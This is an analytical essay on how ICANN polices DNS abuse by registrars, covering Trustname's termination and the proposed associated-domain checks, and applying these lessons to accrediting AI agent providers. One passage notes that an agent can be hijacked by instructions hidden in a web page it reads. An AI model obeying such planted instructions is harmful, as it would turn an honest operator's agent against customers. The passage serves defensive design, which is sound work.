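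In April 2026 ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars, more than in the whole of 2025. According to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026), all eleven had failed to fix breaches that mainly involved overdue fees and information they had not provided. None of the notices was about abuse. According to Murphy, seven of the registrars had the same US owner, the other four were long-defunct Chinese companies, and none appeared to have any names left.

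InstantNames was one of the seven. ICANN first wrote to it about unpaid fees in September 2024, the month all seven companies lost their remaining names and, apparently, their right to sell .com. The company ignored three notices that autumn. ICANN took no further action until February 2026, according to its *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), and the accreditation ended on 17 April, about a year and a half after the company had stopped operating as a registrar.

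The figures for 2025 are similar. ICANN's *2025 Enforcement Reasons for Registrars and Registries* counts eight terminations, six of which cited unpaid fees. Of ten breach notices to registrars that year, seven cited fees and two cited a failure to act against DNS abuse.

Unpaid fees are easy to prove, and a defunct company doesn't contest its termination. Most of these terminations were routine cleanup of ICANN's list of registrars, so their number is a poor measure of how well ICANN polices abuse. The small number of terminations over abuse is also hard to interpret, because a registrar that fears losing its accreditation may improve before ICANN has to act.

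ICANN sometimes terminates a registrar's accreditation over abuse. In September 2026 it terminated Fewmoretaps, an Estonian registrar trading as Trustname, over its handling of abuse reports. ICANN had accredited the company in early 2024. Trustname later advertised itself as "bulletproof" and said it would take down a name only after court orders from three countries. The entry checks could hardly have caught this, because an applicant that plans to ignore complaints will not disclose that plan.

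### What accreditation would need for AI agents

An AI agent can run without being listed, so a rule-maker would have to withhold something other than access to a master list. The best candidate is the right to issue credentials that the largest platforms accept. The certification bodies in S. 5051 and the registrar nodes that OpenAgenet authorises would hold such rights, but these are useful only where platforms check credentials.

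The rule-maker would also have to choose whom to accredit, and the candidates differ in what they can do about a bad agent. A certifier can only withdraw its certificate. A vendor of ready-made agents knows the operators who buy them, but there may be many vendors, and many will resemble resellers because they build on other companies' models and servers. Developers and hosting platforms can stop the agent, but not if the operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines.

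Escrow gives a reason to start with the hosting platforms. A domain name works the same way after it moves to another registrar, so ICANN can terminate a registrar without breaking its customers' websites. An agent may behave differently on another developer's model, so its operator would have to test it again. Moving an agent to another host is usually simpler. A rule-maker could therefore withdraw a host's accreditation with less harm to honest operators than withdrawing a model developer's, which makes the threat more believable. The threat is weaker against the very largest hosts, because their customers could not all move at once. Hosts would also have to check who resells their services and answer for those resellers.

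Any such system would attract shell companies, and fees alone would not keep them out. Drop-catchers pay $4,000 a year for each of hundreds of companies because each extra one brings in business, and a fraudster would make the same calculation. The accrediting body would have to identify the people who ultimately control each applicant and refuse those who had recently lost an accreditation for misconduct, without waiting for them to repeat it. ICANN's draft *Background Screening* rules for companies that want to run a new domain ending are a model for identifying those people, since they cover directors, major shareholders, the ultimate parent company and any individual in control. The accrediting body would also have to check applicants' answers against company records before accrediting anyone. ICANN searched the corporate registers of Delaware, Anguilla and Colorado for Dynamic Dolphin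 only after it had become suspicious.

Dyson's proposal that operators carry liability insurance could also become a condition of entry. The policy would need to cover the harm that agents do, such as taking money for hotel rooms that do not exist, and insurers would have to offer it at a reasonable price in the countries where operators are based.

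## The duty to act on reports of abuse

ICANN's entry checks reveal little about how a registrar will treat complaints, so its duties after receiving them matter a great deal. Before 5 April 2024, section 3.18 of the accreditation agreement required registrars to publish a contact for abuse reports, investigate the reports and respond appropriately, but did not explicitly require them to stop the abuse. A registrar could investigate a report of a fake bank, reply to the sender and argue that it had met its obligations while the site stayed online. An amendment that took effect that day added a duty for registrars to stop abuse and a weaker version for registries. Trustname later lost its accreditation for breaching the new duty, as Murphy describes.

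### What registrars and registries must do

The duty begins when a registrar has "actionable evidence" that somebody is using one of its names for DNS abuse. The registrar must then promptly do what is "reasonably necessary to stop, or otherwise disrupt" the abuse, taking into account how serious the harm is and whom its action might hurt. These terms leave a lot to judgement, and ICANN's *Advisory* explains how ICANN interprets them.

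Only the five listed harms count as DNS abuse, and spam counts only when it delivers one of the other four. A bulk email that advertises fake watches is not DNS abuse, but it would be if it linked to a copy of a bank's login page.

Evidence is actionable when the information readily available to the registrar is enough to reasonably decide whether the abuse is happening. A good phishing report contains the page's full address and a screenshot showing which company it imitates. A registrar still has to investigate a report with little evidence, and ICANN expects it to consider what it can easily see for itself, including the page and the customer's account activity. ICANN encourages registrars to look for abuse without waiting for reports, but only registries have to check their domain names periodically.

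The contracts set no deadline. ICANN asks for "ongoing attentiveness" in proportion to the potential harm, and decides afterwards, case by case, whether a company was prompt. In its examples, a registrar deals with a fake bank within two business days, and a registry acts within six hours of confirming a botnet. ICANN stresses that these times are only illustrations, so a slow registrar can argue that its case was harder than the example.

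Stopping abuse usually means suspending the name, while disrupting it can mean something milder, such as telling the owner of a hijacked website to remove a page. A registry need only contribute to either result, and it can meet its duty by passing the name and the evidence to the registrar. This makes sense for a single phishing site, because the registrar knows the customer. Registries are better placed to act against malware that generates long lists of names across many registrars. In ICANN's example, a registry redirects such names at the request of the police.

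Both kinds of company must make it easy to report abuse and confirm receipt of each report. A registrar's confirmation must identify the registrar, the domain name and the date. The complainant should keep it, because ICANN will want proof that the registrar knew about the problem.

### A rule that the industry voted for

The registrars' and registries' associations proposed the change themselves in November 2022, along with limits that ICANN accepted. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024), the amendments would concern only DNS abuse, not website content or access to registration data.

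Voting ran from 9 October to 8 December 2023. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), reports 80% approval by registries and 94% by registrars. The registrar figure is a share of domain names rather than companies, because ICANN weighted each registrar's vote by the number of names it managed, with an adjustment that, Murphy notes, slightly reduced GoDaddy's influence. The registrar amendment needed 90% to pass, and not voting counted as a "no". Registry approval required a majority of registry contracts and the support of registries that paid two-thirds of all registry fees.

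The rule needed the support of companies managing 90% of names, which were unlikely to back one they found very burdensome. This may help to explain why it has no deadlines. ICANN's explanation is that the negotiators discussed fixed rules but feared they would cause disproportionate suspensions where an honest owner's site had been hijacked, and delay where speed was essential. The second fear is less convincing, since a contract can set a maximum time and still require faster action in urgent cases.

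In September 2023, ICANN's board also rejected a review team's proposal to start compliance action automatically when a registrar's overall level of abuse passed a set threshold. The duty therefore applies to each name separately. A registrar with thousands of phishing sites among its customers breaches it only if it had evidence about particular names and failed to act.

### One fake login page on two kinds of domain

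Suppose that pro-belfius.com had gone live with a copy of Belfius's login page, and that the bank had sent the registrar the page's full address, a screenshot and one of the text messages that led its customers there. The registrar opens the page and recognises the copy. It finds that the customer who registered the name is new, the name is five days old and the site contains nothing else, so suspending the name would not disrupt any legitimate use. ICANN's advisory describes a nearly identical case, in which the registrar suspends the name. The registrar may also lock the name so that the customer cannot move it to another registrar and start again.

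Now suppose the fraudster breaks into a car dealership's website and puts the same page there. The bank's report again contains an address, a screenshot and a text message. The registrar sees the difference only when it examines the name. The dealership registered it three years ago, fills the site with ordinary content, and also uses the name for staff email and several franchisees' sites.

Suspension would still stop the phishing, but it would also take down the franchisees' websites and cut off the company's email. In ICANN's version of this case, the registrar decides that suspension is not appropriate for now. It notifies the dealership and sets a date for removing the page, all within three business days of the report.

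The gentler response leaves the fake page collecting passwords until the dealership acts, so the bank should also write to the hosting company. If the dealership ignored the notice, the registrar would have a stronger case for suspending the domain, since it would be weighing continued theft against inconvenience to an owner who had been warned.

The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. A patient fraudster can buy a name and leave it unused for a year so that it looks established, and a registrar that wants to keep a customer has an incentive to conclude that the name was compromised. ICANN's figures give no sign that registrars often succeed with this excuse. In the abuse cases it resolved with registrars between June 2025 and May 2026, ICANN (2026) classed 143 as malicious registrations and 12 as compromised domains. That is about 8% compromised, half the share NetBeacon found among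 phishing domains in September 2025. But the cases are few and come only from complaints that ICANN chose to pursue.

### Why ICANN closes most complaints

Between July 2025 and June 2026, ICANN closed 14,018 complaints about how registrars had handled abuse. It sent 475 of them (about 3%) to the registrar and closed the rest as invalid or out of scope (ICANN, 2026).

One unusual batch of complaints distorts these figures. ICANN received 4,376 complaints in April 2026, against an average of about 1,050 in the other months, and closed 6,045 in May. Most of the April complaints each alleged phishing, fraud and trademark infringement, which suggests that one sender, or a few, filed them in bulk. Excluding May, ICANN sent 5% of complaints to registrars.

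For each type of abuse, ICANN publishes its reasons for closing complaints. The table covers phishing, by far the most common type, from June 2025 to May 2026.

| Reason for closing a phishing complaint without contacting the registrar | All 12 months | Without May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The name was already suspended | 4,451 | 1,598 |
| No evidence that anyone had first reported it to the registrar or registry | 4,106 | 1,996 |
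| The complainant did not supply information ICANN asked for | 595 | 551 |
| The name had a country ending | 471 | 452 |
| Duplicate complaint | 256 | 249 |
| Other | 49 | 48 |
| Total | 9,928 | 4,894 |

Even without May, about 40% of these complaints failed because the complainant had apparently gone straight to ICANN. Requiring people to contact the registrar first is logical, because ICANN polices the registrar's conduct, and a registrar that has not heard of a phishing site has usually not broken its contract. But fraud victims have no reason to know this, and by the time they have written to the registrar, waited and returned to ICANN, the fraudster may have finished using the domain name. In 2021, a review of ICANN's security work recommended a compulsory central complaints portal, which would have spared people from working out whom to write to.

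A third of the complaints in ordinary months concerned names that were already suspended. In many of these cases the registrar may have done what the contract requires. But ICANN closes such complaints without contacting the registrar, so a registrar that suspended the name just before ICANN looked at the complaint is treated the same as one that acted immediately.

Complaints also failed in large numbers before the amendments. ICANNWiki's *Contractual Compliance* reports that ICANN deemed 85% of DNS abuse complaints (2,279 of 2,676) out of scope between February 2020 and January 2021. The comparison is rough because ICANN may have counted differently then, but it makes it unlikely that the new clause caused so many complaints to fail.

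The 3% figure is therefore poor evidence about how registrars behave, because it mostly measures how well complainants understand ICANN's procedure. The complaint totals don't track the amount of abuse either, and CircleID's *ICANN’s New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* makes this point about complaint numbers in general. The cases that reach registrars are more informative. About two-thirds of the phishing cases that ICANN resolved with registrars ended in suspension, and in about a fifth ICANN recorded that the registrar lacked actionable evidence.

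### Should the list include fraud?

Many complainants want ICANN to deal with more than the five listed harms. In the year to June 2026, ICANN closed 8,108 complaints that alleged fraud, although many of these also alleged phishing. It sent 179 of the 8,108, about 2%, to registrars.

An online shop that takes payment and delivers nothing is arguably phishing if it imitates a well-known shop to collect card numbers. If it trades under its own invented name and asks for a bank transfer, it probably falls outside the definition, because it steals money without tricking anyone into revealing a secret. In that case, the registrar must still investigate and respond to a report of illegal activity, but the 2024 duty to stop or disrupt abuse does not apply.

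Supporters of a wider list can point out that customers lose money to fraudulent shops as well as to phishing, and that a registrar can suspend either kind of name just as easily. Governments raised the definition of DNS abuse in their 2023 comments on the draft amendments, which they called a first step. Registrars can already suspend fraudulent shops under their own terms, but they face no penalty from ICANN if they choose not to.

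The main legal objection to extending the duty to fraud is that ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating the content that domain names carry. The industry also made excluding website content one of its conditions for negotiating, so adding fraud would mean reopening the agreement that led to the vote.

The practical objection is more persuasive. A registrar can check for phishing by comparing the page with the bank's, but it cannot see whether a shop posted a parcel or an investment firm lied about its returns. If registrars had to rule on such disputes, the cautious ones would suspend domains before establishing the facts, and anyone with a grudge against a business could exploit that. Governments could also easily apply a category as broad as fraud to sites they disliked.

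This objection does not apply to every fraud. Some fake shops copy a real shop's name and design, and these are as easy to verify as a fake bank. Extending the duty modestly, to frauds that a registrar can confirm from the page itself, would answer the practical objection but not the legal one.

At a June 2026 meeting, a speaker called DNS abuse "still rampant" even under the narrow definition (GAC 2026, transcript). One could conclude that the list of covered abuses is too short, or that ICANN should enforce the existing list properly before lengthening it. ICANN's current policy work takes the second approach.

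### Checking the customer's other domains

Fraudsters often buy names in batches. If a registrar finds that one name is malicious, the 2024 clause does not require it to look at the same customer's other names, so the fraudster loses them one at a time as people report them.

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops ICANN's policies for generic domain endings, set up a working group on this in early 2026 and left limits on bulk registration for later. The group's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, about six months ahead of schedule, proposes a rule that would require an "associated domain check".

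The check would begin when a registrar had actionable evidence of abuse involving one name, even if the abuse had already ended. Compromised domains would not trigger it, because the owner of a hijacked site has presumably not abused any other name. The registrar would then look for associated names among those it manages. It would not have to contact other registrars, so a fraudster could limit how many names a check finds by spreading them across several registrars.

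The registrar would decide whether names are associated by looking at signs such as a shared account or contact details, similar naming patterns, and shared name servers (the machines that hold a name's technical details). No single sign would always be decisive. The registrar would use information it can reasonably reach in its normal work and would not have to generate new data. It could delegate parts of the check to a reseller but would remain responsible for the result, because a reseller may not want to investigate its own best customer.

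An association alone would not justify suspension. The registrar would have to establish whether the associated names were themselves being used for DNS abuse. Suppose the buyer of pro-belfius.com had thirty more names in the same account, ten with live copies of other banks' login pages and twenty with no website yet. The registrar would have to act against the ten. The twenty are harder because, like the real pro-belfius.com, they have not been used for anything. The registrar could suspend them under its own terms, but the proposed policy does not clearly require it to.

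As in the 2024 clause, the registrar would have to act "promptly", with no fixed deadline. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), which represents business users, had asked in March for mandatory action within a fixed time. Registrars would also have to keep a written description of their procedure and be able to show ICANN what they had checked and done. ICANN would review the policy after two years.

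### Objections to the checks

Civil-society groups worry about innocent customers who have something in common with a criminal. The Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG), which represents non-commercial internet users within ICANN, warned in NCSG (2025) of disproportionate suspensions based on association alone. For example, a web designer might hold two hundred clients' names in one account, and one client might be a phisher. The GNSO's draft guidance addresses this risk by telling registrars not to assume that names with some attributes in common have the same owner.

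NCSG's *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP*, a June 2026 presentation, argued that starting a check should require at least one credible sign of coordinated activity in addition to an abusive name. The group wanted this requirement to reduce the risk that registrars would use checks for profiling and surveillance. It also wanted the policy to say that a check is not a general audit of a customer's names.

The August draft kept the single trigger. It states that the working group does not intend to routinely require reviews of a customer's whole portfolio, but it allows them where the evidence justifies them. The NCSG's extra condition is weak in practice because a registrar often finds signs of coordination only by looking at the customer's other names, which the condition would delay. The registrar already holds the data, which weakens the NCSG's concern about surveillance, and the more serious danger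 is what the registrar does after the check.

Much of the public comment focused on that stage. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports that most commenters supported the idea but wanted limits on evidence. Fatima Cambronero, who commented as an individual, distinguished between the evidence needed to start a check, to link a second name to the first, and to act against the second name. She argued that an association should lead a registrar to investigate the second name but should not prove that the name is abusive. Laura Ndubi asked for a way for registrants to challenge decisions. The internet providers' group, the ISPCP, supported the package but wanted the later review to count false positives, appeals and reinstatements.

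Applying Cambronero's distinction would take honest registrars little time, since a registrar that has found a phishing site can open the customer's other sites in a few minutes. It would also prevent the worst mistakes, but only if registrars follow it. The draft's biggest gap is that none of its eight recommendations gives a registrant a way to contest a wrongful suspension. The NCSG had asked the working group at least to refer the question to the GNSO's council as a priority. A registrar has a strong reason to suspend a doubtful name, because ICANN may ask why it did not, and the customer may be able to appeal only to the registrar that made the decision.

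The working group's chair recorded full consensus on seven of the eight recommendations. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual internet users, objected to the recommendation on the two-year review and to the guidance on safeguards. The group will revise the draft in response to the comments and send a final version to the GNSO's council and then to ICANN's board. If the board adopts it, the policy will bind every registrar without another industry vote.

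### What an equivalent duty for AI agents would need

A duty to act on reports about AI agents could fall on whoever issues the agents' credentials, or on the hosts and developers that can switch them off. The duty would need to be limited to a short list of harms that the company receiving the report could verify, such as taking payment for hotel rooms that do not exist, stealing passwords, spreading malware and breaking into computer systems. Misleading customers would be a poor addition to the list, because it would draw the company into the kind of content disputes that ICANN avoids.

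Evidence would be harder to obtain than it is for phishing. A registrar can open a phishing page, while an agent's fraudulent booking may leave only records. The victim and the hotel each have some, such as messages and payments, and a request signed with the agent's cryptographic key would show which agent sent it. Only the operator's logs are likely to show why the agent acted. The draft AI AGENT Act would make providers keep such logs, but an operator could delay handing them over or edit them first. The duty should set a short deadline for producing logs and allow the company to act on the victim's evidence alone if the operator misses it.

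An attacker can hijack an honest operator's agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, much as one can compromise a domain. The agent can also malfunction with no attacker involved, which has no close equivalent among domain names. In both cases the operator needs notice and a chance to fix the problem, but leaving the agent running for three business days could do a lot of damage, because it might repeat the mistake with every customer.

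A temporary suspension makes more sense for agents than for the car dealership, because the issuer can limit it more narrowly than a registry can. An agent's credential could cover a single version of the agent, as GoDaddy's certificates do, or a single ability, such as making payments. The travel firm could then lose its booking agent for a day while its other agents kept answering customers' questions. The issuer would also need an appeals process and a quick way to restore the credential once the operator had fixed the fault.

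Under the GNSO's proposal, a compromised domain does not trigger a check on the owner's other domains, because one hijacked site reveals little about them. A malfunctioning agent should trigger a check, because its malfunction reveals a great deal about other agents that run the same software, including those of different operators. The company that receives the report should pass it to the developer, who can find out which other operators run that version and warn them. If the operator is malicious, the check should instead cover all of that operator's agents, whatever software they run.

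Whoever runs the system should forward misdirected reports to the right company instead of rejecting them. A customer who has lost money to an agent is even less likely to know who issued the agent's credential than a phishing victim is to know who sold the domain name.

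## From first warning to loss of accreditation

ICANN usually first contacts a registrar that mishandles abuse reports by private email. If the registrar fixes the problem, the public never learns its name. If it does not, ICANN sends sterner letters, publishes a notice of breach and can finally withdraw the accreditation that lets the company sell domain names. The duty to stop abuse took effect in April 2024, and by September 2026 ICANN had ended only one registrar's accreditation for breaching it, that of Trustname, an Estonian company that advertised itself as "bulletproof".

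### Private letters first

ICANN sends up to three private notices, each asking for records and explanations by a set date. Trustname had a week to answer the notice it received on 17 April 2026. If a registrar repeats a fault it had promised to fix, ICANN can immediately send an escalated notice, the last private warning.

ICANN (2026) publishes monthly counts of each step. The figures below cover every kind of complaint about registrars, from phishing to missing data deposits.

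| Step | Public? | Sent to registrars in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | No | 214 |
| Second notice | No | 18 |
| Third notice | No | 5 |
| Escalated notice | No | 7 |
| Notice of breach | Yes | 1 |
| Bar on new sales | Yes | 0 |
| Termination | Yes | 2 |

In the twelve months to January 2026, ICANN sent registrars 2,038 first notices and 245 second notices, so the first notice was enough in roughly seven cases out of eight (ICANN, 2026). Many of the faults were small, though. Of the 241 complaints ICANN resolved with registrars that January, 65 ended when a registrar made an overdue deposit of customer data.

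The public stage starts when ICANN posts a notice of breach on its website, with a dated list of its earlier letters and calls. The registrar has 21 days to cure the breach. Before sending the notice, ICANN's staff check whether the registrar is meeting its other obligations, so a notice about phishing may also cite the registrar for not naming its officers on its website.

If the registrar misses the deadline, the accreditation agreement allows ICANN to bar it for up to twelve months from registering new names or taking over names from other registrars, while existing names keep working. ICANN can instead terminate the agreement on 15 days' notice. It can also terminate the agreement if the registrar has been in serious breach three times within twelve months, even if the registrar corrected the fault each time. The registrar can contest the decision in arbitration.

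### Trustname, February to September 2026

Trustname had fewer than 1,500 generic domain names, according to Domain Incite. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) describes the "Golden Principle of Self-Doubt" on Trustname's website, under which the registrar favoured its customers in doubtful cases, contacted them before acting and let even serious offenders move their names to another registrar. On 31 January 2026, Trustname (2026) announced an "investigation-first" policy to protect cryptocurrency businesses from premature suspension. Registrars do sometimes suspend honest customers, so legitimate businesses had reason to want this policy, but it also suited fraudsters who needed a few more days before suspension.

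ICANN found that Trustname was closing abuse reports without investigating them. Trustname dismissed some because the sender used a free email service, and others for "lack of evidence" without explaining what was missing. On 16 February Trustname put into effect a remediation plan intended to remove the cause of the problem. By April ICANN was investigating the same faults again, and it set out four cases in its *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated 10 June.

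In one case, someone registered a domain name imitating an organisation that runs UDRP proceedings and used it to collect registrants' personal information. The organisation reported the name, but Trustname acted only after ICANN intervened. In another case, a malware report included hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the harmful files. Trustname told the sender it had closed the report because of an invalid "support code", but told ICANN it had investigated.

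In the most revealing case, which also involved malware, Trustname had confirmed that a customer registered a name and used it solely to distribute malware, so suspending it would not have harmed anyone innocent. Instead of suspending it, Trustname told the customer to remove the malicious content, warned that it might suspend the name within three business days, and advised the customer to be "fully ready for domain migration", a hint to take the name elsewhere. ICANN's guidance describes a similar delay, but for an honest owner whose website somebody has hijacked.

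The fourth case concerned several reports sent through Trustname's web form. ICANN asked what steps the company had taken and when, and considered all three of its replies insufficient. The notice gave Trustname until 1 July to explain itself and show that it had a working process.

ICANN sent a second notice on 26 June, before that deadline passed. Someone had reported names that imitated banks and a government tax agency, with screenshots of the fake login pages. Trustname suspended the names several weeks later, after ICANN had contacted it. Trustname admitted that it had acted too slowly and listed new measures, but ICANN could not tell how they differed from those Trustname had already announced.

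The third notice, on 16 July, covered a single name used to steal payment-card details. The person who reported the name had given Trustname all the information it needed by 2 July, but Trustname took until 11 July to confirm the abuse. It told ICANN that it had then suspended the name, but the name was still working on 13 July. Trustname said it had lifted the suspension by mistake and had reinstated it. The name was still working on 14 July, and Trustname suspended it only after ICANN wrote again. Trustname blamed the original delay on a high volume of reports, which its staff read in order of arrival. But it had earlier told ICANN that it was already giving phishing and malware priority.

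ICANN sent a fourth notice in 78 days on 26 August and terminated the agreement the next day, with effect from 11 September. It relied on Trustname's failure to cure the earlier breaches and on the rule allowing termination after three breaches in twelve months, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. The three-breach rule had apparently applied since the third notice, so ICANN could have terminated six weeks sooner. Waiting may have strengthened its position in case of arbitration.

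The delay mattered because the problem was growing. ICANN's Domain Metrica service combines blocklists, which are lists of names that security organisations judge harmful. CircleID reports that the share of Trustname's names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August, while the company was supposedly reforming. Trustname is so small that 10% is at most about 150 names, and one or two customers buying in batches could account for many of them. Even so, the figures don't support Trustname's claim that its measures were working.

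### Moving the customers

Trustname's customers kept their names. Under its De-Accredited Registrar Transition Procedure, ICANN chooses a "gaining registrar", either one that the departing company proposes or the winner of a competitive process, and all the generic names move to it in bulk. According to NetBeacon, registrants pay nothing extra and keep their expiry dates, and the new registrar contacts them with instructions. They can later move elsewhere, though the new registrar may refuse transfers for the first 60 days.

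The procedure protects innocent customers well, but it also moves dishonest customers to the new registrar. The registrar that took over Trustname's names would also have taken over its phishing names, and the duty to act on them once it had actionable evidence. A fraudster could also use the 15 days between notice and termination to transfer names to a registrar of their choice.

### MainReg and .top

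ICANN has also used the public notice for much bigger problems without ending anyone's contract. In January 2026 it sent one to MainReg, a Bulgarian registrar that had grown from about 10,000 names to about 30,000 in a year. Blocklists had flagged 48% of its names for phishing in November 2025 and 45% on 5 January, according to Domain Metrica data reported in *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026).

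ICANN accused MainReg of failing to investigate reports, not of breaching the 2024 duty to stop DNS abuse. The duty to investigate was in the agreement before 2024 and covers illegal activity in general. Leticia Castillo, who leads ICANN's abuse-enforcement team, said in ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) that a January notice concerned nearly 20,000 names allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. Castillo did not name the registrar, but it was presumably MainReg, because ICANN sent registrars only one notice of breach that month. The case shows that the older duty is still useful against fraud outside the definition of DNS abuse.

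MainReg had until 28 January to comply. Murphy reported 18 terminations between January and the start of September, and MainReg was not among them, so it seems to have kept its accreditation. In its *Abuse Handling and Reporting Policy*, MainReg now promises to review allegations of fraud and scams as well as DNS abuse. It is harder to establish whether the company keeps that promise, because ICANN does not publish registrars' replies.

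The notice with the largest known effect went to the registry for .top in July 2024 and was ICANN's first under the new duty. As part of its remediation, the registry built new systems, which Castillo said had enabled it to detect and deal with more than 450,000 malicious names within a few months.

### Two years of results

*ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), by the accredited registrar NiceNIC, summarizes ICANN's 2 June 2026 post on the first two years of enforcement. Between 5 April 2024 and 5 April 2026, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations into whether companies were meeting the new duty, and resolved more than 480. About 66% led the registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8% led it to disrupt the abuse, often where somebody had compromised an honest owner's domain. The investigations led directly to action against more than 25,000 names.

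That is a small number compared with the 450,000 names in .top. Handling individual cases affects only reported names, while a change in a company's systems can affect all the others.

ICANN launched 192 investigations in the first six months, or 32 a month, and the later total implies about 19 a month after that. The later cases were larger, with nearly 70 names for each case resolved, compared with about 18 in the first six months. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* cautions that a change in the number of cases does not necessarily mean enforcement has become stronger or weaker.

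Castillo attributes part of the strain to complaints, which rose by about 52% between January 2025 and January 2026. Most are unusable, but staff still have to check them. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN on the same day, before the registrars had time to act. Fraudsters also make valid complaints harder to assess by using pages that load only under certain conditions or quickly redirect to a legitimate site. ICANN then has to work out whether the registrar ignored the evidence or could not reproduce it.

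### Quiet correction and its critics

From April 2024 to early December 2025, ICANN took 3,919 enforcement actions across all its policies and issued 22 public notices of breach, four of which concerned the new duty on DNS abuse. Castillo argues that the public notices are "the tip of the iceberg", because most companies fix the problem or show that they were complying before ICANN publishes a notice. Over the same period, companies completed 37 remediation plans on DNS abuse. ICANN keeps a record of these plans to spot repeated faults.

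The record of plans helped ICANN act against Trustname by letting it skip the early notices in three of the four spring cases and begin with an escalated one. But Trustname had put a plan into effect and broken it within about two months, so the total of 37 is a poor measure of how many companies stayed reformed. Castillo's best example, the .top registry, followed a public notice, so it is weak evidence for keeping corrections private.

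Governments want more information about how companies deal with abuse. A June 2026 briefing for the GAC lists limited transparency on this among the gaps in the system and calls for fuller reporting. Murphy criticizes ICANN for acting slowly, noting in *"Bulletproof" registrar takes a bullet to the head* (2026) and the earlier posts below it that ICANN took three or four years to remove some defunct registrars that had stopped paying fees. Those cases harmed few people, and ICANN handled Trustname much faster.

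Secrecy puts victims at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank had found a copy of its login page on a Trustname domain in March 2026. ICANN already knew that Trustname had been dismissing valid reports, but the bank did not. If the bank had known, it could have reported the page to Trustname and the registry at the same time instead of waiting for Trustname to reply.

Publishing all 3,919 actions would embarrass companies for mistakes they corrected within a week, and might make them less willing to admit faults. A better rule would be to name a registrar when it repeats a fault after carrying out a plan to fix it. ICANN could then have named Trustname seven weeks before the public notice, on 21 April, when it first sent an escalated notice over a repeated fault.

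### Checks that do not wait for a complaint

ICANN generally carries out two audits a year, one of registrars and one of registries, with help from the accounting firm KPMG. The registry audit it reported on in January 2026 was the first to test the new duty. It covered 21 domain endings, and the auditors reviewed more than 1,800 documents from 14 countries and territories.

Twelve of the 21 registries finished with no outstanding problems. According to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* (2026), most of the problems at the other nine concerned reserved names or errors in the tables of characters that a registry allows in non-Latin names. None concerned DNS abuse. One audited registry was already making changes after a notice of breach over DNS abuse, and the auditors found no fault with its new processes. The registry was almost certainly .top, the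 only one with such a notice when the audit began.

The result is reassuring about registries' procedures, but the auditors tested whether registries understood the duty and had a process for meeting it, not how long phishing sites stay online. Trustname could also describe a process. The registrar audit under way in February 2026 was better targeted, because ICANN chose the registrars with the highest concentrations of reported abuse over 13 months.

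ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), presented to registries and registrars in April, would make such selection routine. Each quarter ICANN would score companies on the concentration of abuse among their names, how quickly they deal with it, suspicious registration patterns and their record with ICANN. It would then review about five to seven of them. Selection would take three weeks, and the investigation and any remediation another nine. ICANN would skip any company already answering detailed questions about abuse in another case and review the next on the list instead.

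In 2023 ICANN's board refused to let a high overall level of abuse trigger enforcement automatically. Under the new plan, a high level would still not be a breach, but it could lead ICANN to look for one. A company like MainReg would be an obvious candidate for such an investigation, and ICANN would not need a victim to complain first.

The plan would cover 20 to 28 companies a year. That is a small number compared with the more than 3,300 accredited registrars, but DropCatch's owner alone holds over 1,500 of those accreditations, and abuse tends to concentrate in a minority of companies. ICANN would judge the programme partly by whether abusive names stayed online for less time over the next two quarters. This is a much better measure than the number of letters sent, although ICANN had not yet set a target for it.

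### A severe penalty and little below it

ICANN has no scale of fines for ignoring abuse. The accreditation agreement lets it recover its enforcement costs, and up to five times those costs after repeated wilful breaches, but its first three notices to Trustname requested explanations and records, not money. A registrar that delays therefore pays little until it loses its accreditation.

The threat of losing accreditation is weaker against large registrars because their names would have to be moved elsewhere. Moving Trustname's names was a modest job, but moving tens of millions from one of the biggest registrars would disrupt honest customers worldwide, and both sides know that ICANN would be very reluctant to do it. A fine for each day that a confirmed phishing site stayed online would work against a registrar of any size.

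Fines could encourage registrars to suspend names too readily when the evidence is doubtful. That risk hardly applies to the malware case, because Trustname had already confirmed the abuse and knew that suspension would hurt nobody else.

ICANN's only existing intermediate penalty is a bar on new sales, and it would have suited MainReg. MainReg's names had tripled in a year and blocklists flagged nearly half of them, so its problem was with new customers. A bar would have stopped it from taking on more without affecting existing ones. Yet in each of its first three letters to Trustname, ICANN threatened only termination.

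ICANN could also set separate deadlines for the different kinds of work that the 21-day period covers. A company may need three weeks to train staff and rewrite its procedures, but not to suspend a name that it knows to be malicious. Each new notice gave Trustname another 21 days, so the evidence of repeated failure did not shorten the time it had to respond.

### What a stepped process for agent providers would need

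A body that accredits companies to host AI agents or issue their credentials could copy ICANN's sequence of private warning, public notice and removal. It would need to act faster at the start, because a travel firm's agent that sells nonexistent hotel rooms can approach new customers all day. The accrediting body should require the provider to stop a confirmed fraud within hours, and allow weeks only for repairing its procedures. If the provider refuses to stop the fraud, the body should be able to cancel that agent's credential itself. ICANN cannot cancel a single domain name, but the designers of an agent registry can still include the equivalent power.

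The body should have penalties between a warning and removal that it would be willing to use against a large provider. It could bar a provider from taking on new operators as soon as the provider missed a deadline. A private body could also collect a deposit proportional to the provider's size at accreditation, and deduct a fixed sum for each day that a harmful agent kept running after the provider had confirmed the harm.

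ICANN could judge Trustname's promises only by waiting for the next bad report. With agents, the accrediting body could test a repair by giving the corrected agent the same booking that went wrong, with an invented customer and no real money. It should repeat the test later without warning, since a provider might fix the one case without fixing the cause.

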